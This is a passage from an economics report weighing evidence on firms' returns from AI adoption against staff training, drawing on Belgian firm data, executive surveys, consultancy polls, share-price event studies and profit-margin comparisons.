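Konings and Vanormelingen studied whether training paid off without AI, using reports from more than 170,000 Belgian firms from 1997 to 2006. Belgian law requires companies to report how many employees they train, for how long and at what cost. Fewer than 10% of the firms ever provided formal training. In a typical year when one of those firms trained staff, just over half its employees took part, for almost 40 hours each and at a cost of more than €1,500 per person.

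More productive firms may train more, so Konings and Vanormelingen used purchases of materials to estimate productivity that managers could see but the accounts did not show. A firm that expects a productive year buys more materials. They also assumed that a sudden jump in productivity could not affect that year's training, because human resources managers had told them firms mostly set training budgets a year ahead.

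Among the larger firms that reported their materials, training another 10% of the workforce was associated with 3.0% more value added in a simple comparison and 2.4% more after this correction. On average across industries, a trained worker produced about 23% more than an untrained one and earned 12% more. The published version by Konings and Vanormelingen (2015) also found that training raised productivity substantially more than pay. Employers therefore kept part of the gain, as the garment company did in the Indian trial.

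These estimates also look too large for a single course. The 12% difference in pay is similar to other researchers' estimates for a whole year of schooling. Some employees may have taken courses every year, so the figure may reflect much more than 40 hours. Employers may also have chosen their most able workers for training, and the correction may not have fully removed that effect.

An earlier study of more than 13,000 Belgian firms, Konings (2008), found that training made firms only 1% to 2% more productive and raised average wages by 0.5%. The later estimate would imply a productivity gain of about 12% for a firm that trained half its staff.

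Even on the smaller estimate, training could pay for itself. Suppose the consultancy trains 50 people at $1,500 each, which costs $75,000. After paying 35% of its revenue to suppliers, the firm has value added of $13 million, so a gain of 1% to 2% is worth $130,000 to $260,000. Higher wages cost $60,000. The training would therefore produce anything from a loss of $5,000 to a profit of $125,000 in a year, before counting staff's paid time in class.

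### Instead of AI or alongside it

The European and Danish evidence supports training alongside AI more than training instead of it. Aldasoro and colleagues estimate that firms with both do better than firms with either alone, and that firms using AI lose more than others when they cut training. If a firm with AI cut training from 1% of its assets to zero, its estimated productivity advantage would fall from 11.3% to 3.5%. The true loss is probably smaller, because some of the difference comes from other traits of firms that train their staff.

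The Belgian studies show that training could benefit firms without AI. They include no firms that use AI, so they cannot show that a firm would do better by choosing training over AI. Firms with fewer than 50 workers saw no significant gain from AI, which may strengthen the case for putting training first there, but Aldasoro and colleagues did not report the training results by firm size, and the corrected Belgian estimates mostly leave out small firms.

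The European data record whether a firm uses AI but not how much, so a firm with ten licenses and one with a thousand both count as users. For a firm that already uses AI, this gives an estimate of the effect of more training but not of more AI. The data also count all training equally, whether it covers using AI, safety or sales, so a manager who accepts the 5.9% figure still wouldn't know which kind to buy.

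## What executives report

Company records show how firms performed with AI, but not how they would have performed without it. Baslandze and colleagues instead asked financial executives how much AI had changed their firms' results. An executive may know that last year's growth came from one large contract rather than AI, while a researcher could not tell that from the accounts. But the answers depend on executives' judgment, and some were judging spending they had approved themselves.

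### Perceived and implied productivity

Baslandze and colleagues surveyed executives between November 2025 and January 2026. They collected 603 responses through the CFO Survey, which Duke University runs every quarter with the Federal Reserve Banks of Richmond and Atlanta, and 145 through professional groups and Duke alumni. The median firm had 118 employees and $46 million in revenue, and 59% of the firms had spent money on AI in 2025.

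The researchers asked how much AI had changed output per worker. They also asked how much it had changed revenue and employment, and used those two answers to calculate a second figure:

implied productivity gain = change in revenue due to AI − change in employment due to AI

| Average gain in labor productivity from AI | 2025 | 2026 (expected) |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived: what executives said about output per worker | 1.8% | 3.0% |
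| Implied by their answers on revenue and employment | 0.6% | 1.8% |

Executives expected larger productivity gains from AI when asked directly than their revenue and employment forecasts imply. At firms with at least 500 employees, they expected AI to raise revenue by 1.8% and reduce employment by 0.7% in 2026, which implies a productivity gain of about 2.5%, but their direct estimate was 3.1%. At smaller firms, they expected the same rise in revenue and a 0.1% increase in employment, which implies a gain of about 1.7%, but their direct estimate was 3.0%.

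If the 100-person consultancy's finance chief gave the average answers for 2025 and staffing had not changed, the perceived gain would be worth $360,000 a year, but the implied gain would be worth only $120,000. A manager who compared the cost of AI with the perceived gain could approve spending that the implied gain would not justify.

At least half of the executives reported no increase in output per worker in 2025, and the implied gain was zero or less for at least three-quarters of firms. These figures include firms that had not bought any AI. Yotzov and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed managers in several countries at about the same time. Baslandze and colleagues say the two surveys had similar results on the few questions they shared, with small effects on productivity and employment so far and moderate ones expected.

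### Why the two figures differ

Baslandze and colleagues think delay mainly explains the gap. In a May 2026 revision of the study, they suggest that AI speeds up some tasks while staff still spend much of their time experimenting and learning, as in the productivity J-curve. They note that in all four broad sectors they studied, the perceived gain for 2025 is close to the implied gain for 2026, which would fit a one-year lag in revenue.

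That match is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same executives forecast the 2026 figure, and someone enthusiastic about AI might give high answers to both questions. The forecast also includes gains from AI that firms had not yet bought, so it doesn't isolate the delayed effect of their 2025 purchases.

Some of the gap may never close. Better service can please customers without raising revenue, and employees may spend the time they save on work that brings in no money. Gibson (2026) reports in *Three actions HR must take to realise growth from AI* that, in a survey of 1,865 employees by the research and advisory company Gartner, only 21% of the time freed by AI went into more innovative work. The rest may still have been useful, but a firm that saves time without selling more or employing fewer people does not raise its revenue per employee.

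The form of the questions probably contributed to the gap too. Executives chose from ranges, and the researchers used the midpoint, so an answer of "1 to 5%" counted as 3%. If AI raised a firm's output per worker by 1.2% and its revenue by 0.8%, the executive would choose "1 to 5%" for the first and "little to no change" for the second, which the researchers would record as 3% and zero. Baslandze and colleagues found a similar gap when they used the ends of each range instead of the midpoint. But even at the low end, this firm's answers would be recorded as 1% and zero, so the check can't rule out the problem.

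Executives may also overestimate AI, like the programmers in METR's first trial, who thought it had saved them time when it had slowed them down. Baslandze and colleagues acknowledge that optimism can affect the answers. Executives in the CFO Survey do have a good record of forecasting their own firms' sales and wages. But their estimates of how much of those sales AI produced are harder to check than their forecasts, because nobody observes the same firm's sales without AI.

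Forecasts about AI have been less accurate. In a 2025 survey by the consulting firm McKinsey, 32% of respondents expected AI to reduce their organization's headcount over the next year. According to McKinsey's *AI job losses fall short of forecasts*, only 14% reported a reduction a year later. The expected tripling of implied productivity gains in 2026 therefore needs checking against actual results.

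### Capital and the size of the AI budget

Capital deepening, meaning more capital per worker, accounted for only about 15% of the implied gain. For 2026, it would contribute roughly 0.3 of the expected 1.8 percentage points, and total factor productivity (TFP) would contribute the other 1.5. During the computer boom of the 1990s, capital and TFP contributed about equally to growth in labor productivity across the economy.

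Much of the difference is due to who owns the equipment. Firms in the 1990s often bought their own computers, while firms using AI today usually pay a subscription to another company that owns the chips, and that subscription doesn't count as capital. When Baslandze and colleagues checked their result by treating part of AI spending as capital, the share changed little, largely because most firms spend so little on AI.

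Firms that had invested in AI had an implied gain for 2025 that was 1.0 percentage point higher than that of firms in the same sector that had not. Among the investors, those that spent more did not have clearly larger gains.

For 2026, a firm that spent twice as much on AI as another expected a gain about 0.3 percentage points larger. The median firm planned to spend $35,000, so doubling its budget would cost another $35,000. A gain of 0.3% on the median revenue of $46 million is $138,000, about four times that extra cost. This comparison does not show what a larger budget would do for any one firm, because the $138,000 is a forecast and firms that expect more from AI have a reason to spend more on it.

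### What firms buy and why

A smaller group of 183 firms reported how they would divide their 2026 AI budgets. Large firms planned to spend 55% on subscriptions, services and training, 31% on developing their own systems and 13% on hardware. For small firms, the shares were 64%, 24% and 7%. Because the first category combines training with subscriptions and services, readers can't use these figures to compare the returns on training staff and buying tools.

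Baslandze and colleagues also asked firms that had invested why they did so. The table shows each motive's average importance, from 0 (not a motive) to 4 (extremely important). The last two columns show how much larger the implied productivity gain was at firms that rated a motive very or extremely important, after allowing for sector and the other motives.

| Motive for investing in AI | Importance | Difference in 2025 gain (points) | Difference in expected 2026 gain (points) |
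|---|---|---|---|
| More efficient production | 2.9 | −0.2 | 1.0* |
| Better decisions and management | 2.7 | −0.4 | −0.3 |
| Reaching or serving customers better | 2.4 | 0.8* | 1.1* |
| New or better products | 2.3 | 0.8* | 1.2* |
| Developing workforce skills | 2.0 | −0.2 | −0.6 |
| Lower labor costs | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Lower other costs | 1.8 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Upgrading equipment and systems | 1.7 | 0.0 | 0.5 |

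*Statistically significant at the 5% level.*

Cutting labor costs ranked near the bottom of executives' reasons for buying AI. It mattered more to large firms, which rated it 2.3 on average, than to small ones, which rated it 1.9. Executives may be reluctant to give this reason, and a firm that wants "more efficient production" may still end up employing fewer people. Still, the answers do not support the idea that most firms buy AI mainly to replace staff.

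Developing workforce skills ranked just as low, and firms that considered it important had no larger gains. This seems to conflict with the European data in the previous section, where AI was worth more at firms that spent more on training, but the American question was about motives rather than spending. A firm may also stress skills because its staff are struggling with AI. Baslandze and colleagues suggest that training takes longer to raise revenue than the one or two years they studied.

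Among firms that had not invested in AI in 2025, the most common reason was that the technology was immature, cited by 42%. Privacy and a workforce not trained to use AI came next, each cited by 36%. Firms worried about skills may have to train their staff before spending on AI.

O'Bannon (2026), in *Gartner Says Enterprises Risk Undermining AI Returns Through Early SG&A Cuts*, reports that 46% of respondents to a Gartner survey planned to pay for AI with new money that would increase total spending. Their firms can expand AI without cutting training or maintenance budgets, but they give up whatever else the new money could have bought, including more staff.

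### Why the headline shares range from 3% to 74%

Surveys by consultants and business schools usually report what share of organizations benefit from AI rather than how much they benefit. Three recent surveys produced very different shares.

Gartner's figures from October 2026 led to headlines that only 3% of organizations save money with AI. Gibson reports that 97% could not achieve the cost savings they wanted "through productivity alone". TechSpot's *Gartner says only 3% of organizations are getting AI cost savings from productivity* (2026) describes the 3% as organizations that exceeded their savings targets, which is a stricter test. By either description, a firm could save a lot and still be among the 97% because it had hoped to save more. Gibson mentions surveys of 297 heads of human resources and 1,865 employees but does not link the 97% to either.

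McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026) covers a survey with a much easier test, which is whether AI made any positive contribution to operating profit. McKinsey partner Dan Tinkoff says in ITPro's *A striking finding this year is the gap between individual gains* that 37% of organizations reported such a contribution, while 80% of respondents said AI had improved their own productivity. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* says the survey sampled 1,719 people in 97 countries, at all levels of seniority. A junior manager can judge whether AI helps with a report but may have little idea how it affects company profit.

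The highest figure comes from an October 2025 survey by the Wharton business school and GBK Collective, a marketing strategy consultancy. *The AI Value Levers* (Schatsky, 2026), a review for Harvard's Belfer Center, reports that 74% of respondents described their return on generative AI as positive, including 35% who called it significantly positive. At companies with at least $2 billion in revenue, 57% reported a positive return. Stefano Puntoni, who co-wrote the survey, told Schatsky that these answers reflected the "vibe" and were closer to a perception than to an objective financial measure.

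| Survey | Share with a benefit | Who answered | What counted | Surveyor's business |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gartner, October 2026 | 3% | Unclear | Reaching the desired cost savings through productivity alone | Sells research and advice |
| McKinsey, May–June 2026 | 37% | 1,719 people at all levels of seniority | Any positive contribution to operating profit | Sells consulting |
| Wharton and GBK, October 2025 | 74% | Business users of generative AI | A return the respondent considered positive | A business school and a consultancy |

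The three surveys could classify the same company differently even if it answered all of them accurately. Suppose the consultancy spends $300,000 on AI, hoping to save $500,000, and actually saves $350,000. Its profit rises by $50,000, which Wharton would count as a positive return and McKinsey as a contribution to operating profit. Gartner would include it in the 97% because it missed its target by $150,000.

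The same surveyor can also get different results by asking a different question. Gartner (2025) reported that 88% of human resources leaders had seen no significant business value from AI tools. The 97% figure from a year later is about cost savings, so the rise does not mean that AI became less useful.

In November 2026, Stoller (2026) reported in *Why HR may be the bottleneck and the fix to true AI ROI* that the AI-Driven Enterprise Institute had examined nearly 17,000 AI projects at S&P 500 companies and found a reported financial result, such as savings or new revenue, for 3% of them. This figure is a share of projects rather than companies. Companies have good reasons not to disclose savings that rivals could copy, so a project without a reported result may still have made money.

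Published success stories can also overstate the benefits. Stoller describes AI agents that cost $20 to $30 a week to track competitors' prices for Domino's, replacing consultants who cost thousands of dollars a month. The figures come from Brainbase Labs, which runs the agents.

Gartner and McKinsey sell advice to companies, so they can benefit from either a low share, which can persuade executives that they need help, or a high one, which can persuade them to start a project. Gartner presented its 97% alongside recommendations for human resources departments. The Duke and Federal Reserve researchers had less commercial interest in the results, and they published how they turned answers into numbers. Gartner gives less detail. As TechInformed pointed out, its release on another AI survey did not define the smallest gain that counted as a "positive return".

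None of the three shares measures how much a firm earned. In McKinsey's previous survey, 39% of companies reported some effect on operating profit, but Schatsky notes that most of them put it below 5% of that profit. For a consultancy with an operating profit of $1.5 million, that would be less than $75,000. The share of companies reporting any effect was slightly lower in 2026 than the year before, even though AI had improved and more companies were using it widely.

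### Innovation against cost cutting

Schatsky interviewed 30 executives about 22 uses of generative AI that they believed had helped their business. AI reduced the human effort needed for a task in 91% of these cases, but added new products or capabilities in only 36%. He concludes that companies concentrate too much on saving labor, and argues that they tend to earn more when they use AI for innovation and growth than when they use it to cut costs.

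The interviews cannot show which approach pays better, because Schatsky found the executives through his own professional network, discussed only uses they considered successful, and did not ask about costs, savings or added revenue. The missing figures can matter a great deal. Aprio, an accounting and consulting firm, is investing $300 million over five years in an AI program that its chief digital officer says frees about 20,000 additional hours every four months. If each saving occurs only once, the program would free 300,000 hours over five years, at $1,000 each. If each saving recurs every four months and new ones are added to it, the total would be 2.4 million hours, at $125 each. Aprio would need large benefits besides saved time at $1,000 an hour, but at $125 the hours alone might justify much of the cost.

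Schatsky relies on three earlier studies for his main claim. In a 2024 study of AI workers, Babina and colleagues found that firms investing in AI grew mainly through new products. However, sales per worker did not rise, and the study did not compare these firms with firms that used AI to cut costs. Mithas and colleagues made a similar comparison in a 2012 study and found that revenue growth from information technology raised profitability more than cost savings did. But they studied older technology, which was slower to take over the work of office staff.

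The third is the survey by Baslandze and colleagues, in which firms that stressed products and customers had larger gains. Firms that considered lower labor costs important expected an additional gain of 0.4 points in 2026, with a margin of error from about −0.6 to 1.4. That range includes the 1.2 points for firms that stressed new products, so the table of motives does not clearly show a difference between the two strategies and gives Schatsky only limited support.

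Revenue per employee also favors innovation. If AI helps the consultancy sell $100,000 more work with the same staff, revenue per employee rises. If AI cuts its spending on suppliers by $100,000, revenue per employee stays the same, although profit rises by $100,000. The additional sales would add only $65,000 to profit if travel, subcontractors and other costs used up 35% of that revenue. A study of profit could therefore rank the two strategies differently.

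Firm size also matters. When Baslandze and colleagues gave larger firms more weight, the link between customer service and productivity weakened, while cost reduction became more important. An insurer with thousands of claims processors has more routine work to automate than a 20-person design studio, which might gain more from using AI to find clients.

Savings are also more common than extra revenue. Schatsky cites a survey by the consulting firm Deloitte in which 40% of companies had reduced costs with AI and 20% had increased revenue. More companies may have tried to cut costs than to raise revenue, so these figures don't show how often each effort succeeds. They are compatible with Schatsky's view if the revenue gains were much larger than the savings, but the survey did not report the size of either.

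Gartner surveyed organizations piloting or using AI and other technology that can run parts of a business with little human help. Digital Terminal's *Gartner Highlights Disconnect Between AI Savings and Business Value* reports that about 80% had reduced their workforce, and that the proportion was nearly the same among those with high returns as among those with small or negative ones. Job cuts were therefore not linked to higher returns, but they did not clearly harm returns either. Even if this counts as evidence against cutting jobs, it does not by itself show that innovation pays off.

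Reorganizing work may matter more than the choice between growth and savings. In a survey of 1,973 managers, Gartner (2025) found that business units that redesigned their work were twice as likely to exceed their revenue goals as those that only supplied AI and encouraged people to use it. Better-run units may be more likely both to redesign work and to exceed their goals, and managers can set goals that are easy to exceed. Still, the result agrees with the trial of 515 startups, where firms that studied how to reorganize around AI earned more than firms with the same tools.

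Growth from a new use of AI can be as temporary as a cost saving. Schatsky describes Envisioning, an innovation consultancy that expected AI to make the research it sold easy for others to produce. It now gives the research to some clients free and charges for live sessions with its staff, in which executives discuss the findings.

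## Share prices, profit margins and AI-linked job cuts

Executives who report on AI are often judging their own decisions. Investors lose money when they misjudge a company, and its share price reflects their combined opinion within minutes of an announcement. But that opinion is a forecast of profit, so it needs to be checked against what the company later earns.

### How an event study works

Economists use an event study to estimate how much a piece of news changed a company's share price. From the months before the news, they work out how the share usually moves with the market. They then calculate:

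expected return = α + β × market return

abnormal return = actual return − expected return

Here β measures how strongly the share tends to move with the market, and α is its usual return on a day when the market doesn't move.

Suppose the 100-person consultancy is listed on a stock exchange, with an α of zero and a β of 1.2. On the day it announces an AI project, the market rises by 1% and its shares rise by 3.2%. The expected return was 1.2%, so the abnormal return is 2%. Since the company is worth $15 million, investors have added about $300,000 to its value.

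The $300,000 is what investors think the project's future profits are worth, after its costs. The consultancy has not yet earned anything from the project. If the project disappoints investors, the shares should later lose that amount, but a study of the first few days would miss the loss.

A small share-price reaction to an announcement is hard to interpret. If investors already thought a project worth $1 million was 70% likely, the firm's market value would already include $700,000 for it, and the announcement would add only $300,000. Unrelated news can also easily move a share by 2%, so researchers average the reactions to many announcements. If a typical share moves by 2.5% a day for other reasons, the average reaction across 200 independent announcements has a standard error of about 0.18%.

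The choice of β matters more over longer periods. In a separate paper on risk, Babina, Fedyk and colleagues note that little was known about whether AI investment makes a firm's shares more sensitive to the market. If AI investment raised β from 1.0 to 1.3 in a year when the market gained 10%, a researcher using the old β would find an abnormal return of 3%, even though that return only compensated shareholders for taking more risk.

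### Reactions to AI and AI spending

In *Generative AI and Firm Values* (2023), Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang estimated how much of each occupation's work a system like ChatGPT could do, then used each American public company's mix of jobs to calculate its exposure. In the two weeks or so after ChatGPT's release, the most exposed companies' shares returned about 0.4 percentage points a day more than those of the least exposed, or roughly 4% over ten trading days.

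Hardly any of these companies had bought generative AI by then, so the premium reflected investors' guesses about who would benefit. It does not show whether they were right. Exposed companies were also more likely to do office or technical work, so any other good news for such businesses in those two weeks would have looked like an effect of ChatGPT.

Announcements of actual AI spending have had less effect. Kurter and Bhatti, in *The Effect of AI Investment Announcements on Adopting Companies Abnormal Returns*, studied 138 announcements by 53 companies in Britain's FTSE 100 share index from 2019 to 2023. The average share-price reaction was slightly positive but not statistically significant. This is compatible with Babina and colleagues' finding that firms that hired more AI workers had higher market value. Those firms had years to grow, while an announcement reveals only a plan.

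Even so, *Market Feedback about Emerging Technologies* reports that firms adjust their AI investments after seeing how the market responds to their plans. The pattern is stronger when investors have more expertise and the firm faces more uncertainty. The researchers think managers are learning from investors. If investors misjudge AI, their mistake can therefore affect how much firms spend on it.

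### Job cuts attributed to AI

Ma (2026), in *90% of executives say AI hasn’t boosted productivity*, describes a University of Pittsburgh team's research on American public companies over five years. The team combined hundreds of announcements of AI investments and layoffs with thousands of financial reports and millions of employee reviews from Glassdoor.

Announcements of AI investment and of job cuts due to AI became more frequent together. Some companies began cutting jobs before they invested, to free up money for AI. Ma concludes that managers treat job cuts as part of their AI strategy. However, both kinds of announcement would also increase if executives became more willing to mention AI. In the payment records described earlier, which don't depend on announcements, the heaviest AI spenders typically added staff.

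Shares barely moved on average when companies announced AI-linked cuts. A few jumped, but more than half fell or stayed nearly flat. According to Particle.news' *Goldman Sachs Finds ‘AI’ Layoff Announcements Now Drive Stock Declines*, Goldman Sachs found that shares fell by about 2% after layoffs that companies presented as automation or restructuring. The bank's analysts think investors have turned against such cuts, which could explain why its figure is lower than Ma's five-year average.

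The news channel CNBC followed share prices for longer. Briefs.co (2026) reports that 13 of the 23 companies in CNBC's tally were trading lower on May 15, 2026 than on the day they tied layoffs to AI. Those 13 fell by around 25% on average, but this figure leaves out the ten companies whose shares did not fall. The tally also uses ordinary prices rather than abnormal returns, so a share that rose by 5% while the market rose by 15% would count as a success.

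Ma interprets the muted reaction as a sign that job cuts have hidden costs, but it may also occur because investors often infer bad news about the business from a layoff announcement. Suppose the consultancy dismisses ten people, and investors think the savings add 6% to the company's value. They also infer that it has lost a large client, which they think lowers its value by 6%. The share price doesn't move, even though the job cuts save exactly as much as management promised.

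### Whether the cuts undermine AI's gains

Ma argues that job cuts turn employees against AI and that this hostility lowers productivity. Employees' comments about AI were much more negative than their reviews overall. They complained most about job security, but also about poor training and leadership on AI. After a company announced AI-linked layoffs, sentiment toward AI fell sharply. Companies whose employees felt better about AI were also more productive.

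Sentiment fell after layoffs, so the cuts probably caused some of the hostility. But blaming AI may not have made them much more upsetting than other cuts. Glassdoor found that words expressing anxiety appeared 67% more often in reviews in the first year after a layoff of any kind, and 90% more often in the second. AI can also worry staff who have seen no layoffs. In a summary of research on generative AI, Cai, of Columbia Business School, reports that affected employers hired less, and that their employees worried more about job security and rated chief executives lower.

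Allwork.Space reports that a quarter of Glassdoor reviews that listed AI as a drawback also mentioned layoffs, and that 13% of workers' complaints were that AI distracted the company from its core business or made things worse for customers. Glassdoor cautioned that the link with layoffs partly reflects where AI-related change is concentrated.

Evidence that hostility lowers productivity is weaker, because a struggling company may have low revenue per employee, job cuts and unhappy staff for reasons other than AI. Goldman found that companies announcing cuts had weaker profit growth than others in their industries, while their capital spending, debt and interest costs grew faster. According to Tom's Hardware, the consultancy Oxford Economics likewise attributes most layoffs blamed on AI to ordinary business conditions. It argues that if AI were already replacing workers on a large scale,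 productivity should be rising faster.

Ma responds to this objection in an interview in the Miami Herald, *As students protest artificial intelligence, Pitt professor cautions*. He says employees at the more than 3,200 companies his team tracks are mostly still satisfied with their employer even when they dislike its use of AI. Their hostility to AI is therefore not just general unhappiness. But the companies with the most hostile staff could still be the ones with the worst problems.

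The two explanations make different predictions:

| Comparison | If job cuts lower productivity through hostility to AI | If weak firms cut jobs and have unhappy staff |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity before the cuts | About the same as at similar firms | Already low or falling |
| AI-linked cuts against other layoffs of the same size | Staff turn against AI more after AI-linked cuts | Little difference |
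| Firms with the same earlier profit and overall staff satisfaction | Those with more hostility to AI are less productive | Little difference |

Goldman's finding about profits fits the weak-firm explanation, and nobody has published results for the other two comparisons. Ma's article doesn't give the size of the link between sentiment and productivity, so readers can't judge how much of it might remain after accounting for earlier profits.

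Managers' optimism about AI in about 10,000 earnings-call transcripts had no significant link with productivity. Ma takes this as evidence that employees' attitudes matter more. But managers were almost always optimistic, so their optimism could not explain much of the difference in productivity between companies. They were also mostly talking about the future. Acharya and colleagues found that about 95% of statements about AI and productivity on earnings calls from 2000 to 2025 referred to future gains.

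Workforce reductions had no correlation with returns on AI in the Gartner survey described earlier, which *AI isn't paying off in the way companies think* (Angelo, 2026) also reports. If layoffs greatly reduced the benefit of AI, companies that cut jobs should have reported lower returns. The layoffs may still have reduced productivity, with savings on wages offsetting the loss. The evidence supports Ma's warning that AI-linked cuts upset the employees who remain, but it doesn't show that the cuts cost a company more than they save.

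### Public signs of AI adoption

In *Do AI Adoption Signals Predict Company Performance*, Li, Tao and colleagues (2026) tested whether outsiders can identify successful AI users from public information. The draft, dated July 2026, came out of a student program at Carnegie Mellon University run with Larridin, a technology firm that rates companies on AI. CIO Dive gives its release date as August 12. Larridin supplied some of the ratings the students tested, so it had an interest in the result.

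The students used Larridin's January 2026 ratings and also had a language model score companies' annual reports. A report scored 1 for specific detail if it used only buzzwords, and 5 if it described AI systems in use and gave measured business results. Companies that gave more detail grew revenue faster, usually measured in the first quarter of 2026 against a year earlier.

| Score for specific detail about AI | Companies | Average revenue growth |
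|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −9.4% |
| 2 | 100 | 7.3% |
| 3 | 141 | 9.1% |
| 4 | 149 | 13.4% |
| 5 | 5 | 46.2% |

The top and bottom scores cover only seven companies, so the middle rows are more informative. Li and colleagues estimated that companies ranked highest for detail grew 8.0 percentage points faster than those ranked lowest (plausible range about 2 to 14 points), after adjusting for sector, size and earlier growth. Larridin's own ratings did not clearly predict growth after the same adjustments.

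Among the 196 companies with complete data, the estimate for detail fell to 6.1 points and was no longer statistically significant. A growing company may also have more money to deploy AI and more good results to describe. Li and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and treat the result as a correlation.

None of the public signs of AI adoption was linked to changes in operating margin (operating profit as a share of revenue). Li and colleagues conclude that AI is helping companies grow rather than cut costs. But Help Net Security's *When companies get specific about AI, revenue growth looks different* points out that the study did not directly measure job cuts or particular kinds of cost. Savings in one department could have paid for new AI projects in another, leaving the margin unchanged.

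Profit can also rise when the margin doesn't change. If the consultancy earns $1.5 million on revenue of $20 million, its margin is 7.5%. If revenue grows by 8% at that margin, profit rises by $120,000. Whether the owners are better off depends on how much they had to invest to get that growth.

The signs of AI adoption did not predict risk-adjusted share returns over the next four months either. Li and colleagues suggest that share prices already reflected this public information. If investors know in January that a company uses AI well, they bid up its share price then, and later buyers should expect only an ordinary return.

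The test could also have missed a real effect. If companies' four-month returns typically differ from the average by 20 percentage points for other reasons, a test of about 500 companies could reliably detect a gap between the highest- and lowest-ranked companies only if it was about 6 points or more. A gap of 3 points a year, which investors would consider large, is only 1 point over four months.

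Shares in 25 suppliers of AI infrastructure did much better, rising by an average of 44.9% over the four months, compared with 1.8% for companies in industries with heavy physical assets. After allowing for sector and size, the gap was 31.6 percentage points. These figures exclude Nvidia and four other large chip companies.

A language model sorted the companies into groups using its general knowledge of them, which may have included which ones were benefiting from AI. The gap therefore describes the boom rather than a strategy that an investor could have followed. It also provides little evidence about whether companies that buy AI profit from it.

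### Profit margins outside technology

Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, has tracked whether companies that buy AI are benefiting financially from it. He compares the Magnificent Seven, a group of giant technology companies that includes Microsoft and Nvidia, with the other 493 companies in the S&P 500.

Apollo's *Profit margins rising for the S&P7 and declining for the S&P493* (2025) shows that during 2025, analysts raised their forecasts of that year's profit margins for seven companies in the S&P 500 and lowered them for the other 493. Early in 2026, Apollo's *No Impact of AI Expected for Corporate Earnings Outside Tech* reported that forecast earnings had risen significantly for the seven since April 2025 but were basically unchanged for the 493. By June, revenue per employee was rising at the seven and falling at small companies, according to Apollo (2026).

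In August, Slok (2026) argued in *The Buyers of AI Are Still Waiting for the Payoff* that heavy AI spending by S&P 500 companies outside the Magnificent Seven was not showing up in their profit margins. Margins had halved since 2015 in health care, and were stuck near 6% in consumer staples and near 8% in consumer discretionary.

These figures are good evidence against a large, widespread rise in profit margins from AI, but weaker evidence that AI has brought no financial benefit. Health care margins began falling long before ChatGPT, and nobody knows what they would have been without AI. In February, Slok himself acknowledged that AI's effects might follow a J-curve and take time to appear in the data (Fortune, 2026).

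An average can also hide gains at a few companies. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* found that margins were 12.6 points higher at companies outside technology that had deeply integrated AI, but there were only 19 of them. Even if AI caused the whole difference, it would raise the simple average across 493 companies by only about half a point.

A paper summarized by the asset manager Mirova reports much larger savings. In the year after companies disclosed AI use, their ratio of production costs to sales was 23% lower and their production costs per employee fell by 14%, which implies that sales per employee rose by more than 11%. For a company whose production costs take 60% of revenue, the lower ratio would add almost 14 percentage points to its margin. If AI produced gains that large at many companies, they should be easy to see in Slok's charts, so much of the gain probably comes from other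 differences between companies that disclose AI use and those that don't.

In a June note, *AI: The ROI Runway Could Be Long Outside the Tech Sector*, Slok (2026) argued that the share prices of companies that sell AI rest entirely on the promise that margins among the 493 will eventually rise. In August, Slok (2026) added that profit margins in AI are not highest for the companies that deal with the end customer, as they are in many other businesses.

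The claim about share prices is too strong. Suppose the consultancy saves $500,000 in wages by paying $300,000 for AI, and competition forces it to pass on the remaining $200,000 to clients through lower fees. Its profit stays at $1.5 million while revenue falls to $19.8 million, so its margin rises only from 7.5% to 7.6%. The AI seller still earns $300,000, and the consultancy has to keep paying because its rivals use the same tools. AI sellers need customers to keep buying, and customers can do so even if their margins barely rise, but they would eventually stop if AI saved them nothing.

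### Employee satisfaction and later returns

Some evidence suggests investors have undervalued companies that treat their staff well. Alex Edmans (2011), in *Does the Stock Market Fully Value Intangibles?*, studied companies on a published list of the 100 best American employers. From 1984 to 2009, a portfolio of their shares returned 3.5% a year more than its exposure to four common sources of risk and return would predict. Compared with other companies in the same industries, the advantage was 2.1% a year.

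Edmans tracked a hypothetical portfolio that bought the shares after the lists were public, rather than measuring the immediate price reaction as an event study does. Investors could have bid up the shares as soon as the lists came out, so the shares' later gains suggest that the market was slow to recognize the value of satisfied employees. The companies also repeatedly reported higher profits than analysts had forecast, which is hard to explain if their shares were simply riskier.

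Later research has mostly supported the finding. Hamid Boustanifar and Young Dae Kang (2022), in *Employee Satisfaction and Long-Run Stock Returns, 1984–2020*, still found an advantage of 2% to 3% a year after adding more recent data. In *Employee Satisfaction, Labor Market Flexibility, and Stock Returns Around the World*, Edmans, Li and Zhang found higher returns in countries where firms can hire and fire easily, such as the United States and Britain, but not in countries with more rigid labor markets, such as Germany. They suggest that where regulation already guarantees workers good treatment, spending more on it may bring fewer benefits.

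*Crowdsourced Employer Reviews and Stock Returns* (Green, Huang and colleagues, 2019) found that companies whose Glassdoor ratings improved had higher share returns afterward than companies whose ratings worsened. Rising ratings also went with growing sales and profitability. This makes Ma's link between employee sentiment and productivity more believable, but it raises the same question of cause. Employees often know that sales are improving before investors do, and may rate a company more highly because its prospects are good.

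None of these studies tested whether a company should spend its next dollar on staff instead of AI. Employee satisfaction depends on managers, pay and job security as well as training, so spending more doesn't guarantee a company a place on the list of best employers. But the studies suggest that a manager who cuts spending on staff to please investors may get a higher share price at first and lower returns later.

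The record on employee satisfaction is much longer than the four-month record on AI adoption, so the two are not equal tests. An advantage of 3.5% a year comes to about 1.2% over four months, which is far too small for Li and colleagues to have detected.

### Heavy investment and later returns

Companies that increase their investment fastest have tended to have lower stock returns afterwards. Titman, Wei and Xie (2004), in *Capital Investments and Stock Returns*, compared each company's capital spending, as a share of its sales, with its own average over the previous three years. A company that went from spending 4% of sales to 8% would count as doubling its investment. Companies with the largest increases later returned about 2 percentage points a year less than those with the smallest.

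Cooper, Gulen and Schill (2008) used a broader measure in *Asset Growth and the Cross-Section of Stock Returns*. They ranked American companies each year from 1968 to 2003 by growth in total assets, which can come from acquisitions and unsold goods as well as new equipment. The slowest-growing tenth returned about 18% in the following year and the fastest-growing tenth about 5%, with larger companies given more weight.

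One explanation is that managers waste money when they have plenty of it. Titman and colleagues found the pattern mainly at companies with high cash flow and little debt, whose managers have the most freedom to spend. It disappeared in years when hostile takeovers were common and a wasteful manager was more likely to lose control of the company. Another explanation is that investors may expect too much from a company that has been growing quickly.

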